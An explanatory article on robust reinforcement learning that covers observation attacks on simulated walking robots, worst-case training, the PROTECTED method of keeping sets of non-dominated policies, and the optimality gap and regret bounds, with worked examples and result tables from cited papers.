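# Robust reinforcement learning with sets of non-dominated policies and adaptation at deployment

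## Background: policies, attacked observations and changed dynamics

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number, called the reward, for how good the result was. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing actions from what it observes. Robust reinforcement learning studies policies that keep working when deployment differs from training, whether because a sensor misreads, someone tampers with the readings, or the machine or the ground under it has changed.

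The usual approach is to train one policy for the worst disturbance the designer considers, which tends to reduce performance when the disturbance is mild or absent. An alternative is to train a small set of policies, none of them redundant, and choose among them during deployment based on how they perform. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, built such a system, called PROTECTED, to defend against tampered observations. Other groups have built policy sets for robots whose bodies or surroundings change.

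### A walking robot as a decision problem

Walker2d, a common test task, is a simulated robot with a torso and two legs that moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, the reference page for the task, the agent observes 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities. Every 0.008 seconds, it sets the torque at each of the six joints to a value between −1 and 1. At each step the reward is 1 for being upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. The run ends if the walker falls, meaning that its torso drops below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian. Otherwise the run lasts 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

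An episode is one complete run, and its return is the total reward collected during it. Under this task's reward formula, a walker that stands still for all 1,000 steps has a return of about 1,000, and one that averages three metres a second has a return of about 4,000. A walker that sprints and falls after a second has a very low return because it collects no reward after the fall.

The mathematical form of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which Liu and colleagues write as a tuple (S, A, T, μ₁, r, H). S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and μ₁ is the distribution of the starting state (for the walker, a standing pose with a tiny random disturbance). The function r gives the reward for each step, and the horizon H is the number of steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends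 only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In the theory, each reward lies between 0 and 1, so a return lies between 0 and H. The walker's rewards would need rescaling to fit.

A policy π may choose its action deterministically or sample it from a probability distribution. The starting state, the policy and the environment can all be random, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. Policies are therefore judged by their expected return, which researchers estimate by averaging over episodes, often 50. Much of the work on these tasks trains policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely when they turned out better than expected and limits how far the policy can change in a single update.

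### Attacks on what the agent observes

Everything so far takes for granted that the agent sees the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, dropped that assumption and put an attacker between the world and the agent. They called the result a state-adversarial MDP, and most later work, PROTECTED included, uses their model. One step goes as follows:

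1. The world is in a true state s.
2. The attacker sees s and picks a state ŝ from B(s), the set of states it may show in place of s.
3. The agent sees only ŝ, and its policy chooses an action a.
4. The reward r(s, a) and the next state, drawn from T(· | s, a), both follow from s and not from ŝ.

The fourth step sets this model apart from others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. An error in the coordinates does not move the car, but a route that would be safe from the reported position can take it into a wall. In the walker's case, the attacker might report a torso slightly more upright than it is. The agent then applies torques that suit the upright posture, and the simulator computes their effect on the leaning one. At the next step the attacker starts from the walker's actual new state, so small errors can build on each other.

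An attacker is a rule ν that maps true states to displayed ones, and J(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π against that attacker. If the attacker always shows the true state, there is no attack, and the expected return is called the natural return. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker's rule never changes. Liu and colleagues let the attacker vary its rule from step to step, pick it at random when an episode begins, and use an entirely different rule in the next episode.

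The set B(s) limits what the attacker can show the agent. Without it, the attacker could hide the true state completely and the problem would be trivial. In the experiments on simulated robots, B(s) contains every ŝ with ‖s − ŝ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is the attack budget. The attacker can therefore change every number in the observation by up to ε at every step. The budget applies to normalised observations, which put joint angles and velocities on a comparable scale. For Walker2d, ε is usually 0.05, so the attacker can shift each of the 17 readings by up to roughly a twentieth of its typical variation.

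Budgets from different papers are not always comparable, even when the symbol is the same. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, define ε as a limit on the whole sequence of perturbations in an episode, so whatever the attacker uses at the first step reduces what is left for later steps.

### Why memory can help

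When an attacker alters observations, the agent can use a single observation only to narrow the true state down to those from which the attacker could have produced it. The agent's problem is then partially observable, and the standard model is the partially observable MDP (POMDP). In a POMDP, the best action generally depends on the history of observations and actions, whereas in an ordinary MDP the current state is enough.

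The gain from history is easiest to see in the way an ideal agent would keep track of its situation. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, describe it with a belief b, a probability for each possible true state. After action a and a new observation ŝ′, Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′) ∝ P(ŝ′ | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum on the right gives the probability of each current state s′, based on the probabilities of the previous states and the agent's action. The factor P(ŝ′ | s′) then weights each candidate state by how likely the attacker was to show ŝ′ if the true state was s′. A reported tilt therefore gets less weight if the walker could not have reached it from its last few postures, even if the tilt looks plausible on its own.

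However, P(ŝ′ | s′) is the attacker's rule, and the agent does not know it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, proved that the agent faces an ordinary POMDP when the attacker's rule is fixed. That model describes a sensor with fixed error probabilities, so it does not cover an attacker that picks its rule in response to the policy. Belaire and colleagues also distinguish random sensor noise from an attacker's purposeful errors. A history can help the agent infer the true state, but how to interpret it depends on the attacker.

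The 2021 paper also gives some evidence that memory helps. In a small grid world, where the attacker could report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, a POMDP solver found a controller with eight memory states that almost cancelled the effect of a fixed attack. Such solvers can't handle larger tasks, so the researchers used an LSTM for those, a neural network that carries information forward from step to step. On Walker2d they trained policies against a learning attacker and then measured the return under the most damaging attack they could find. The LSTM policy's return was 3,219, compared with 2,213 for a policy without memory. With ordinary training, the returns were only 1,259 and 1,086, so memory seems to help mainly when the policy is trained against an attacker. Each figure describes a single agent, the median of 21, and returns varied widely between episodes, so the ordering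 is more reliable than the exact gaps.

Liu and colleagues therefore let a policy depend on the whole history of displayed states and actions in their theory. In their experiments, they use a small LSTM in the policies for only two of the four tasks.

### When the world itself changes

In a dynamics shift, the observations are correct but the transition function T is different, for example because the robot is heavier, a joint has failed or the floor is slippery. Walker2d's version history contains an example. According to the Farama Foundation, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9 in versions 2 to 4, and version 5 sets both to 1.9. The right foot now slides less and takes more force to move. A policy trained on version 4 and run on version 5 would receive correct angles and velocities, but its right leg would respond differently to the same actions.

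For choosing among policies, the most important difference between attacked observations and changed dynamics is that an attacker intends harm. It can tailor its perturbation to the policy it faces, and it may switch tactics or stop between episodes, so what the agent learned earlier may no longer hold. A change in dynamics, such as new friction, is not chosen to exploit a policy's weaknesses and may not affect them. It also often stays the same for the rest of the deployment, so what the agent learns about it in one episode still holds in the next.

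The boundary between attacked observations and changed dynamics is less sharp in the mathematics. The theory of robust MDPs treats the dynamics as if an adversary chose them and plans for the most damaging transition function in a permitted set, although the agent always sees the true state. Liu and colleagues point out that an observation attack also changes the dynamics from the agent's side, because the displayed states no longer follow one another as the true ones do. An agent whose torques produce unexpected readings cannot always tell whether the readings are wrong or the leg is faulty.

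Disturbances can also affect other parts of the loop. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark of more than sixty tasks with disruptions to the observed state, the reward, the action or the environment, and they note that most robust methods address only one type. Attacks on actions, which alter the torques after the policy has chosen them, have their own literature.

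### The test tasks and the attacks

Most of the experiments on observation attacks use Walker2d, Hopper and two similar tasks, which all run on the physics simulator MuJoCo. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* traces this family of tasks back to 2016. The body descriptions below come from the Farama Foundation for Walker2d and Hopper, and from MOSAIC's *MuJoCo*, a software platform's documentation, for the other two. The observation sizes and budgets come from Liu and colleagues, who took the budgets from earlier work.

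| Task | Simulated body | Numbers observed | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, moves by hopping | 11 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | two legs, walks in a plane | 17 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | two-legged cheetah, runs in a plane | 17 | 0.15 |
| Ant | four legs | 111 | 0.15 |

Returns can be compared within a task but not between tasks, because the reward formulas differ. The version of the task also matters a little. Before version 5, for example, Walker2d gave the bonus for being upright at every step, even if the robot had fallen.

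Six attacks recur in these experiments, and they differ mostly in how far ahead they look. Random noise shifts the observations by chance amounts within the budget, without taking the agent into account. PGD (projected gradient descent), a search method familiar from work on fooling image classifiers, looks for a permitted observation that changes the agent's action. MAD (maximal action difference) looks for the permitted observation that changes the action most. Belaire and colleagues call PGD and MAD myopic because both disturb the present action without accounting for its later effects. Robust SARSA (RS) accounts for these effects by learning to estimate the return that follows from each action and steering the agent towards actions with low estimates.

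The remaining two attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, learn a whole strategy. For the attacker, a fixed policy and its environment together form an ordinary MDP, so SA-RL trains the attacker with reinforcement learning, using the agent's losses as the attacker's reward. The attacker can therefore learn to cause a failure many steps later. PA-AD, which Sun and colleagues introduced in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), uses a learned "director" to decide in which direction to push the agent's behaviour and an "actor" to find an observation that pushes it that way. Its search is usually more efficient than SA-RL's, and Liu and colleagues treat PA-AD as the strongest attack available. A stronger attack may still be possible, so the return a policy keeps against any particular attack is only an upper limit on what it would keep against the best attacker the budget allows.

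### Two phases: train a set, then choose

PROTECTED has a training phase and a deployment phase. During training, an algorithm builds a set of policies one at a time, each time searching for a policy that does better against some attacker than those already in the set. A policy is redundant if a random mixture of the others does as well against every attacker, so the finished set should contain only non-dominated policies. The set has five policies in the main experiments.

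The networks stay fixed at deployment. A procedure called the selector draws one policy from the set at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends. It then uses the return to adjust the probability of drawing each policy, so that policies that do well are drawn more often. The selector does not have to identify the attacker or reconstruct the true states. For a set of five policies it keeps five weights, so adaptation takes far less computation than retraining a network, but the selector needs a measured return after each episode.

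## Why a single trained policy can fail

PPO policies trained without an attacker do well on the four simulated robots until someone alters what they observe. Belaire and colleagues tested five such policies per task, for 50 episodes each, and recorded these average returns:

| Task | No attack | MAD | PGD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,128 | 1,110 | 128 | 167 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 | 680 | 730 | 427 |
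| HalfCheetah | 5,794 | 1,491 | −27 | −388 |
| Ant | 5,620 | 1,288 | 1,844 | −121 |

PGD removes 97% of the return on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, the average return under PGD is about zero, with a standard deviation of 1,288. A large negative return can mean that the robot is going the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues saw this in 2021, when an attacker they trained against Ant and HalfCheetah policies made the robots run backwards, whereas a strong earlier attack had made them stop.

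Some of the losses in the table reflect large attack budgets. Belaire and colleagues allowed 0.1 for PGD and 0.15 for MAD, two to three times the usual 0.05 for Walker2d. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) kept to the usual budgets. On Walker2d, MAD lowered PPO's return only from 4,662 to 4,507, and random noise lowered it to 4,628. With the same budget, however, the learned attacks did far more damage: SA-RL cut the return to 719 and PA-AD cut it to 336. The damage therefore depends mostly on which errors the attacker chooses, and when, rather than on their size.

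Zhang and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. The first is in the neural network, whose output depends on its input in a highly non-linear way, so a small, well-chosen change to the input can produce a very different action. An attacker with access to the network can calculate such a change, whereas random noise seldom produces one. The second weakness is in the policy itself. In a small grid world, they computed the best policy exactly, using a table of actions and no neural network. An attacker that misreported the agent's position as a neighbouring cell still made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. The right move in one cell was wrong in the next, so a smoother or more accurate network would not have helped.

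Errors also build up over an episode. After a few steps, the robot may be in postures it rarely encountered in training, where its actions could be poor even if the readings were correct. If it falls, it loses the rest of the reward.

### Failure without an attacker

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that learns to cross a forest with several paths. Ordinary training favours the shortest path, so the agent may learn only that one. If an obstacle later blocks that path, the policy fails, even though a slightly longer path is still open. The policy was optimal in the training forest, but training did not require the agent to learn an alternative. Kumar and colleagues therefore train several different solutions in advance.

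A policy can also fail when its usual route is still open. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, trained agents to play Overcooked, a game in which two characters cook and serve onion soup. Before a game began, they changed the kitchen in up to three small ways, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. In one layout, the average score fell from 549.5 to 23.5 with random changes, and to 4.9 with changes chosen to harm the agents' performance.

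The agent saw these objects correctly, and the rules of the kitchen had not changed. Wang and Liu also assume that the objects barely obstruct the characters. They attribute the collapse to unfamiliar observations, which made the agents behave unreasonably. This kind of failure can happen without an attacker, since a careless cook could leave a dish in the wrong place.

### Training for the worst case

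The established defence is to include the attacker in training. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return against its own most damaging attacker:

max_π min_ν J(π, ν).

Liu and colleagues measure how far a policy falls short of this aim by its exploitability:

Expl(π) = max_π′ min_ν J(π′, ν) − min_ν J(π, ν).

The first term is the best worst-case return that any policy can achieve, and the second is the worst-case return of π. A policy that solves the max-min problem therefore has zero exploitability. Suppose the best achievable worst-case return is 3,000, and two policies each earn 3,000 under the strongest attack. With no attack, one earns 3,200 and the other earns 5,000. Both have zero exploitability because the measure depends only on the worst case.

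The best-known methods for this objective, ATLA-PPO (2021) and PA-ATLA-PPO (2022), have to train an attacker as well as the agent. In ATLA-PPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, the attacker first learns to reduce the return of a fixed agent, then the agent learns to cope with a fixed attacker, and the cycle repeats. PA-ATLA-PPO keeps this alternation but uses PA-AD as the attacker, which gives the agent a stronger opponent.

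WocaR-PPO, which Liang and colleagues published in 2022, estimates the lowest return that could follow each action under attack and steers the policy towards actions with high estimates. It also discourages the policy from acting very differently on similar observations. According to Belaire and colleagues, it needs less than 40% of the training data that PA-ATLA-PPO uses on HalfCheetah.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, argue that max-min training can err in two opposite ways. The worst attacker is hard to find, so training may use a weaker one, making the policy seem safer than it is. The permitted set may also include attackers that would never occur in practice, which makes the policy too cautious. The researchers observed that these errors do not cancel out. Their method trains against a distribution of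 harmful attackers and maximises a low quantile of the return, a level that the agent exceeds in most episodes.

### What robustness costs

Liu and colleagues object to worst-case training because real attacks are often weaker than the worst case. An attacker has to get past the sensors' protections, which limits how often and how strongly it can interfere. The most damaging attack is also hard to learn, especially with limited computing power. If most episodes involve a weak attack or none, a policy trained against the strongest attack gives up some return in them to preserve more return in the few with strong attacks.

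Li and colleagues measured this loss in performance. They trained 17 agents per method and reported the median. Each cell in the table below gives the natural return, then the lowest return under any of six attacks at the usual budgets. "Max-min" is plain worst-case training, and "mixed" adds the ordinary objective of maximising natural return. BARPO is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
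|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Max-min | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Mixed | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Plain max-min training lowers the natural return by between 32% and 72%. It also does badly under mild interference. With random noise on Walker2d, its return is 1,815, compared with 4,628 for PPO. It improves return only against strong attacks, where the gains are large.

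Most of this loss in natural return, however, comes from how the policy was trained. Adding the ordinary objective restores almost all of the natural return on HalfCheetah and Ant, and the worst result is still far better than PPO's. WocaR-PPO even has a higher natural return than PPO on Hopper, though this may be partly due to a weak PPO baseline. PPO reached only 3,081 there, about a thousand less than in Belaire and colleagues' tests. In those tests, WocaR-PPO had a lower natural return than PPO on all four tasks, by 4% to 24%.

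In the Overcooked experiments, Wang and Liu tried RADIAL, a method that trains policies to withstand small errors in their observations. In the layout where ordinary agents had scored 549.5, RADIAL scored 303.5 with nothing changed and only 39.7 after random changes. The method lowered the normal score by nearly half and gave very little protection against random changes, which it was not designed to handle.

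Wang and Liu's method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), raised scores in both normal and altered kitchens. It first teaches the agent to act in altered kitchens much as it did in the original one, so that it can earn some reward there. It then continues reinforcement learning on a mixture of original and altered kitchens. In the same layout, the agent scored 612.2 with no changes, 364.9 after random changes and 247.8 after harmful ones. Normal scores rose in all six layouts, even compared with agents given the same amount of extra training without the defence. Robustness and normal performance can therefore improve together for this type of disturbance. Observation attacks are harder to defend against in one respect, because they can make two states that require different actions look the same.

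### Whether one policy can be best in both cases

A policy π* that is optimal for the task without attacks is also optimal under attack if the attacker can only show observations that do not change the optimal action. This means the attacker may show ŝ in place of s only when π*(ŝ) = π*(s). Li and colleagues build on theoretical work from 2024 that restricts the attacker in this way.

Whatever the attacker shows, π* takes the same action it would take without an attack, so J(π*, ν) equals its natural return for every permitted attacker. No other policy has a higher natural return, and a policy's worst-case return cannot exceed its natural return, so no policy has a higher worst-case return than π*.

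Li and colleagues believe that the condition holds in most practical tasks, but it fails in Zhang and colleagues' grid world, where neighbouring cells require different moves. Zhang and colleagues' earlier work showed that, without such a restriction, there may be no single memoryless policy that is best in every state. A walking robot probably lies between these cases. A small error in its reported tilt seldom calls for a completely different torque, but it may call for a slightly different one, which could matter when the robot is close to falling.

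Even if the condition holds, training may not find π*. Policy-gradient methods change the network in whichever direction raises the objective and stop when no small change helps. Li and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that max-min training converges to such a stopping point, which need not be the best policy overall. The same is true of ordinary training. In their experiments, ordinary training usually stops at a policy that has a high natural return but is easy to attack, while max-min training usually stops at a robust policy with a low return.

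One explanation for the low returns is that the strongest attacker reshapes the objective. The max-min objective is a policy's natural return minus the damage this attacker can do, which is small for robust policies and large for fragile ones. If the path from a mediocre robust policy to a good one passes through fragile policies, the objective drops along the way, and training cannot get across in small uphill steps. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies stopped at a low return.

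BARPO changes the attacker's goal during training to make these valleys shallower. Its attacker looks for the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most, even if another observation would reduce the agent's return more. The method also includes the ordinary objective. BARPO's natural return is higher than PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d, 4% lower on HalfCheetah, and 7% lower on Ant. These losses are far smaller than those from plain max-min training.

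The policy in the theory would lose nothing under attack, but BARPO still loses between 34% and 64% of its return under the worst of the six attacks. The experiments do not show whether training still fails to find that policy or the condition does not hold at these budgets.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar conflict for attacks on actions. The method estimates both the ordinary return and the worst-case return, and uses both to update the policy. When the two updates conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. Nie and colleagues report that this improves robustness while maintaining normal performance. The designer still has to choose how to weight the two objectives.

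### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Training can also fail because the attacker is so strong that the agent earns almost no reward whatever it does, which leaves it nothing to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from severe interference on open ground, but the same interference makes crossing the bridge virtually impossible. If another route is nearly as good, the agent should learn to avoid the bridge. If the bridge is the only route, the attack has to be weak enough for the agent to learn to cross it.

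They therefore adapt the strength of the attack to the agent's situation. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, for each state s and action a, an agent that has adapted to it can still obtain an expected return of at least

Q_worst(s, a) + α[Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)].

Q_normal is the best expected return from that point without an attack, and Q_worst is the best expected return from that point under the strongest permitted attack. If these are 100 and 20, then α = 0.6 requires that a return of 68 remain possible. An α of 1 allows no loss, and an α of 0 allows the strongest permitted attack.

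The value of α also determines how much normal return the agent should give up for safety. Roughly, the agent should switch to a safer action when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in the normal case. For α = 0.6, the gain must be more than 1.5 times the loss.

The best achievable returns are unknown in a large task, so the method estimates them with neural networks, using a slowly updated copy of the current policy in place of the best one. At each step, it looks for the greatest attack strength that still allows the required return. It then draws the actual strength at random, mostly from below that limit but sometimes from above it, so that the estimates cover the whole range.

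Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with observation attacks. Training at one fixed attack strength produced policies that were robust only near that strength. Training with random strengths made policies robust over a wider range, but a policy trained with α = 0.6 had higher returns at every strength tested, including with no attack. These results come from a preprint with three training runs per setting on a single task, and the method has not yet been tested with changed dynamics.

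### When a set could do better

A set of the fixed-strength policies might help if attack strength varies between deployments, because each policy could be the best choice for some of them. In the same experiment, though, a single policy with better training covered the whole range of strengths, so there was no need to choose between policies.

The general requirement can be written down. Suppose each condition ν, meaning a particular attacker or no attacker, occurs with probability p(ν). The best single policy has an average return of

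max_π Σ_ν p(ν) J(π, ν),

whereas a set Π̃ from which the agent always picks the right policy has an average return of

Σ_ν p(ν) max_{π∈Π̃} J(π, ν).

If a set of policies contains the best single policy, choosing the best member for each condition performs at least as well as using that single policy throughout. It performs better only if conditions vary and no single policy is best in all of them. Even then, a single policy with memory can be hard to beat, because it may recognise the condition and adjust during an episode.

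Li and colleagues' results for Ant come close to meeting this requirement. They cover RADIAL and SA-PPO, a 2020 method that penalises large changes in action between similar observations.

| Policy for Ant | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 5,367 | 4,227 | 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 4,358 | 2,364 | 3,261 |
| BARPO | 5,024 | 3,367 | 2,825 |

An agent that used SA-PPO in the first two conditions and RADIAL in the third would beat BARPO in all three. The comparison is imperfect because SA-RL and PA-AD train a new attacker for each policy, so the figures in a column come from different attackers. An attacker trained against SA-PPO might do less harm to RADIAL, or it might harm both.

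Switching between BARPO and SA-PPO would add much less on Walker2d. BARPO has the highest return there against both learned attacks, and its return without an attack is only 143 points below SA-PPO's.

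## What makes a set of policies good: domination, optimality gap and regret

Li and colleagues' results for Ant suggest that two policies can sometimes do better than one. To build such a set, a designer has to know which policies to include and how much return the set loses by leaving out the rest. Liu and colleagues call a policy dominated if the set can do without it, and they measure this loss by the set's optimality gap. The gap also limits how much return an agent can lose during deployment because its set was badly chosen.

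An invented example with four policies and two conditions shows how these definitions work. The numbers are expected returns.

| Policy | No attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 5 |

A resembles an ordinary PPO policy, with a high natural return that drops sharply under attack. B does better under attack than without one, which can happen if a policy has learned to correct for errors that occur only under attack. C has the highest worst-case return, so max-min training would favor it.

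### Redundant policies

Neither A nor B makes D redundant on its own. A earns more than D when there is no attack, but only 2 under attack, where D earns 5. B beats D under attack and loses to it otherwise. However, the agent can also mix A and B by drawing one of them at random for each episode. If it draws A a third of the time, its expected returns are

no attack: ⅓ · 10 + ⅔ · 4 = 6

strong attack: ⅓ · 2 + ⅔ · 7 ≈ 5.33.

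The mixture matches D when there is no attack and beats it under attack, so the set {A, B} dominates D.

No mixture of A and B can replace C in this way. The agent must draw A at least a third of the time to earn 6 without an attack, but at most a fifth of the time to earn 6 under attack.

In the formal definition, Π is the collection of all policies and Π̃ is the set that the agent keeps. A policy π outside the set is (δ, Π̃)-dominated if there is a mixture ω of the policies in Π̃ such that, for every attacker ν,

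J(π, ν) ≤ E_{π′∼ω}[J(π′, ν)] + δ.

The number δ is the shortfall the designer is willing to accept. If the inequality holds with δ = 0, the set dominates π. A member of the set is non-dominated if the other members do not dominate it. The same mixture has to work against every attacker, so the probability of drawing A can't depend on whether there is an attack. For C, the best mixture of A and B draws A with probability 3/11 and earns 62/11, or about 5.64, in both conditions. C earns 4/11 more, so it is (4/11, {A, B})-dominated.

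Whether a policy is redundant depends on which attacks the designer considers. If D earned 8 under a third attack and A and B earned 5 each, {A, B} would no longer dominate D. Redundancy also depends on what else is in the set. Two identical copies of C dominate each other, so a designer pruning a set has to remove policies one at a time. Liu and colleagues compare this pruning to the elimination of dominated actions in game theory. Checking every policy in a large set would take too much computation, so they build a small set from scratch instead.

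### The optimality gap

The optimality gap is the most return, over all attackers, that the agent loses by being limited to the set:

Gap(Π̃, Π) = max_ν [ max_{π∈Π} J(π, ν) − max_{π′∈Π̃} J(π′, ν) ].

For each attacker, the formula compares the best policy overall with the best policy in the set. If the gap is at most 0.5, for example, then for every attacker the set contains a policy whose return is within 0.5 of the best possible.

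To compute gaps in the example, suppose that A, B, C and their mixtures are the only policies available. D adds nothing, because C alone dominates it. The attacker may also randomise, so let q be the share of episodes in which it is absent. The average returns are then

A: 2 + 8q  B: 7 − 3q  C: 6.

B is the best policy when q is below 1/3, C between 1/3 and 1/2, and A above 1/2. The gap of a set is the largest distance between the highest of the three lines and the highest line in the set.

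| Set | Optimality gap | Share of episodes without an attack at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 5 | 0 |
| {B} | 6 | 1 |
| {C} | 4 | 1 |
| {B, C} | 4 | 1 |
| {A, C} | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 4/11 ≈ 0.36 | 5/11 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | any |

C, the policy that max-min training aims for, has the smallest gap of any single policy. The best pair is A and B, however, so starting with C and adding a second policy does not produce the best pair. A and B are each the best available policy in one of the two extreme conditions, so {A, B} would have no gap if the attacker could only be always present or always absent. C is needed only when the attacker is unpredictable. At q = 5/11, the agent cannot tell before an episode whether it will need A or B, and each averages 5.64, while C averages 6.

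The gap of {A, B} and the amount by which C falls short of being dominated are both 4/11. They are equal because expected return is linear in the probabilities of both the agent's and the attacker's mixtures. The minimax theorem applies, so it makes no difference whether the agent commits to a mixture before the attacker is chosen or responds to the attacker. The optimality gap is therefore the smallest δ for which the set (δ, Π̃)-dominates every policy outside it. It follows that adding a (δ, Π̃)-dominated policy to the set can reduce the gap by at most δ.

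*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same measure for unknown dynamics and calls it robust regret.

The gap is much harder to measure on a walking robot, because the formula requires the best possible policy against every attacker. Experiments can only show that the gap is at least a certain size. If researchers find an attacker against which a policy outside the set earns 500 more than any member of the set, the gap is at least 500. If they find no such attacker, the gap may be small, or the search may have been poor.

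### Regret over a series of episodes

The gap assumes that the agent already uses the right member of its set. At deployment it has to find that member by trying policies out, which costs return as well. Suppose the agent runs policy πᵗ in episode t and meets attacker νᵗ. Its regret over T episodes is

Regret(T) = max_{π∈Π} Σₜ [J(π, νᵗ) − J(πᵗ, νᵗ)].

This is the return that the agent would have gained by using the best single policy from the start. The regret within the set, Regret_Π̃(T), has the same formula, except that the comparison policy must come from Π̃. Liu and colleagues prove that

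Regret(T)/T ≤ Regret_Π̃(T)/T + Gap(Π̃, Π).

The proof is short. Let G be the highest total that any single policy could have earned against the T attackers, G̃ the highest total for a policy in the set, and E the agent's own expected total. Then

Regret(T) = G − E = (G − G̃) + (G̃ − E).

The second bracket is the regret within the set. We can bound the first by considering an attacker that picks one of ν¹, …, νᵀ with equal probability at the start of each episode. The model allows such an attacker, and a policy's expected return against it is that policy's average return over the T episodes. So (G − G̃)/T is the difference in expected return against this attacker between the best policy overall and the best policy in the set. The optimality gap is the largest such difference over all attackers, so (G − G̃)/T cannot exceed it.

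A better selector reduces the regret within the set but cannot make up for a missing policy. Better training reduces the optimality gap. Enlarging the set can also reduce it, but the selector then has more policies to try.

Suppose the attacker is absent in 90% of episodes. C earns 6 per episode, and A earns an average of 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 2 = 9.2. An agent that has only C has zero regret within its set because it has no other policy to choose. It still earns 3.2 less per episode than A, even though C has zero exploitability. The bound allows a loss of up to 4.

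Limiting the agent to {A, B} doesn't lower the return it can reach in this case, because A is the best policy available. The agent loses return only while it is finding out that A is best. Even if it ran B in a fifth of the episodes, and these were attacked as often as the rest, it would average 8.22. C would be the better choice if the attacker were absent from between a third and a half of the episodes, but by at most 0.36 per episode.

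An agent can have low regret and still earn less than it could have, because regret compares it with a single fixed policy. An agent with zero regret earns an average of 9.2, while one that knew in advance which episodes would be attacked could use B in those and A in the others, for an average of 9.7. Regret also assumes that the sequence of attackers would have been the same under another policy, but an attacker that reacts to the agent's behaviour might have acted differently.

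### Why the comparison has to be limited

Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee, against every sequence of attackers, that its regret against all policies grows more slowly than the number of episodes while depending only polynomially on the numbers of states, actions and steps. So although it would be simpler to do without a set and minimise this regret directly, no algorithm can do so efficiently in general.

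Their proof uses a task that works like a combination lock. The agent starts in a good state. At each step, one of two actions keeps it there, and the other sends it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. It earns a reward of 1 only if it is still in the good state at the end. The attacker always displays the same dummy state, so the agent can't tell from its observations which actions were right. If the right action can vary from step to step, the agent has to try whole sequences of actions until one works, and there are about 2ᴴ sequences for H steps, or roughly a million for 20 steps.

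The result holds even if, for each true state, the attacker can show only that state or one other. But the other state has to differ greatly from the true one in its dynamics and rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that the result may not apply to a robot whose readings can change only slightly, if its dynamics and rewards also change smoothly with its state, and they leave that question open.

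### How large a good set has to be

A small optimality gap is useful only if the set of policies is also small. Under the guarantee that Liu and colleagues use, the number of episodes the selector needs for a given average regret grows slightly faster than the number of policies.

If a problem has finitely many states, actions and steps, the set of all deterministic policies is finite and has an optimality gap of zero, provided it includes policies whose actions depend on everything displayed so far. An agent with a randomised policy could make all its random choices before the episode begins, one for each history that might arise. Those choices form a deterministic policy, so a randomised policy is equivalent to a random draw from the deterministic policies, whoever the attacker is. Against any particular attacker, at least one of the deterministic policies does at least as well as the randomised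 one, so the agent never needs a policy from outside the set.

This set is far too large to use. A deterministic policy specifies an action for every sequence of displayed states. With two states, two actions and three steps, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences and so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies. With ten steps, there are 2,046 sequences, and the number of policies has 616 digits. Liu and colleagues give the size of the set as O((SA)ᴴ), but that is the number of possible histories, which is much smaller than the number of policies.

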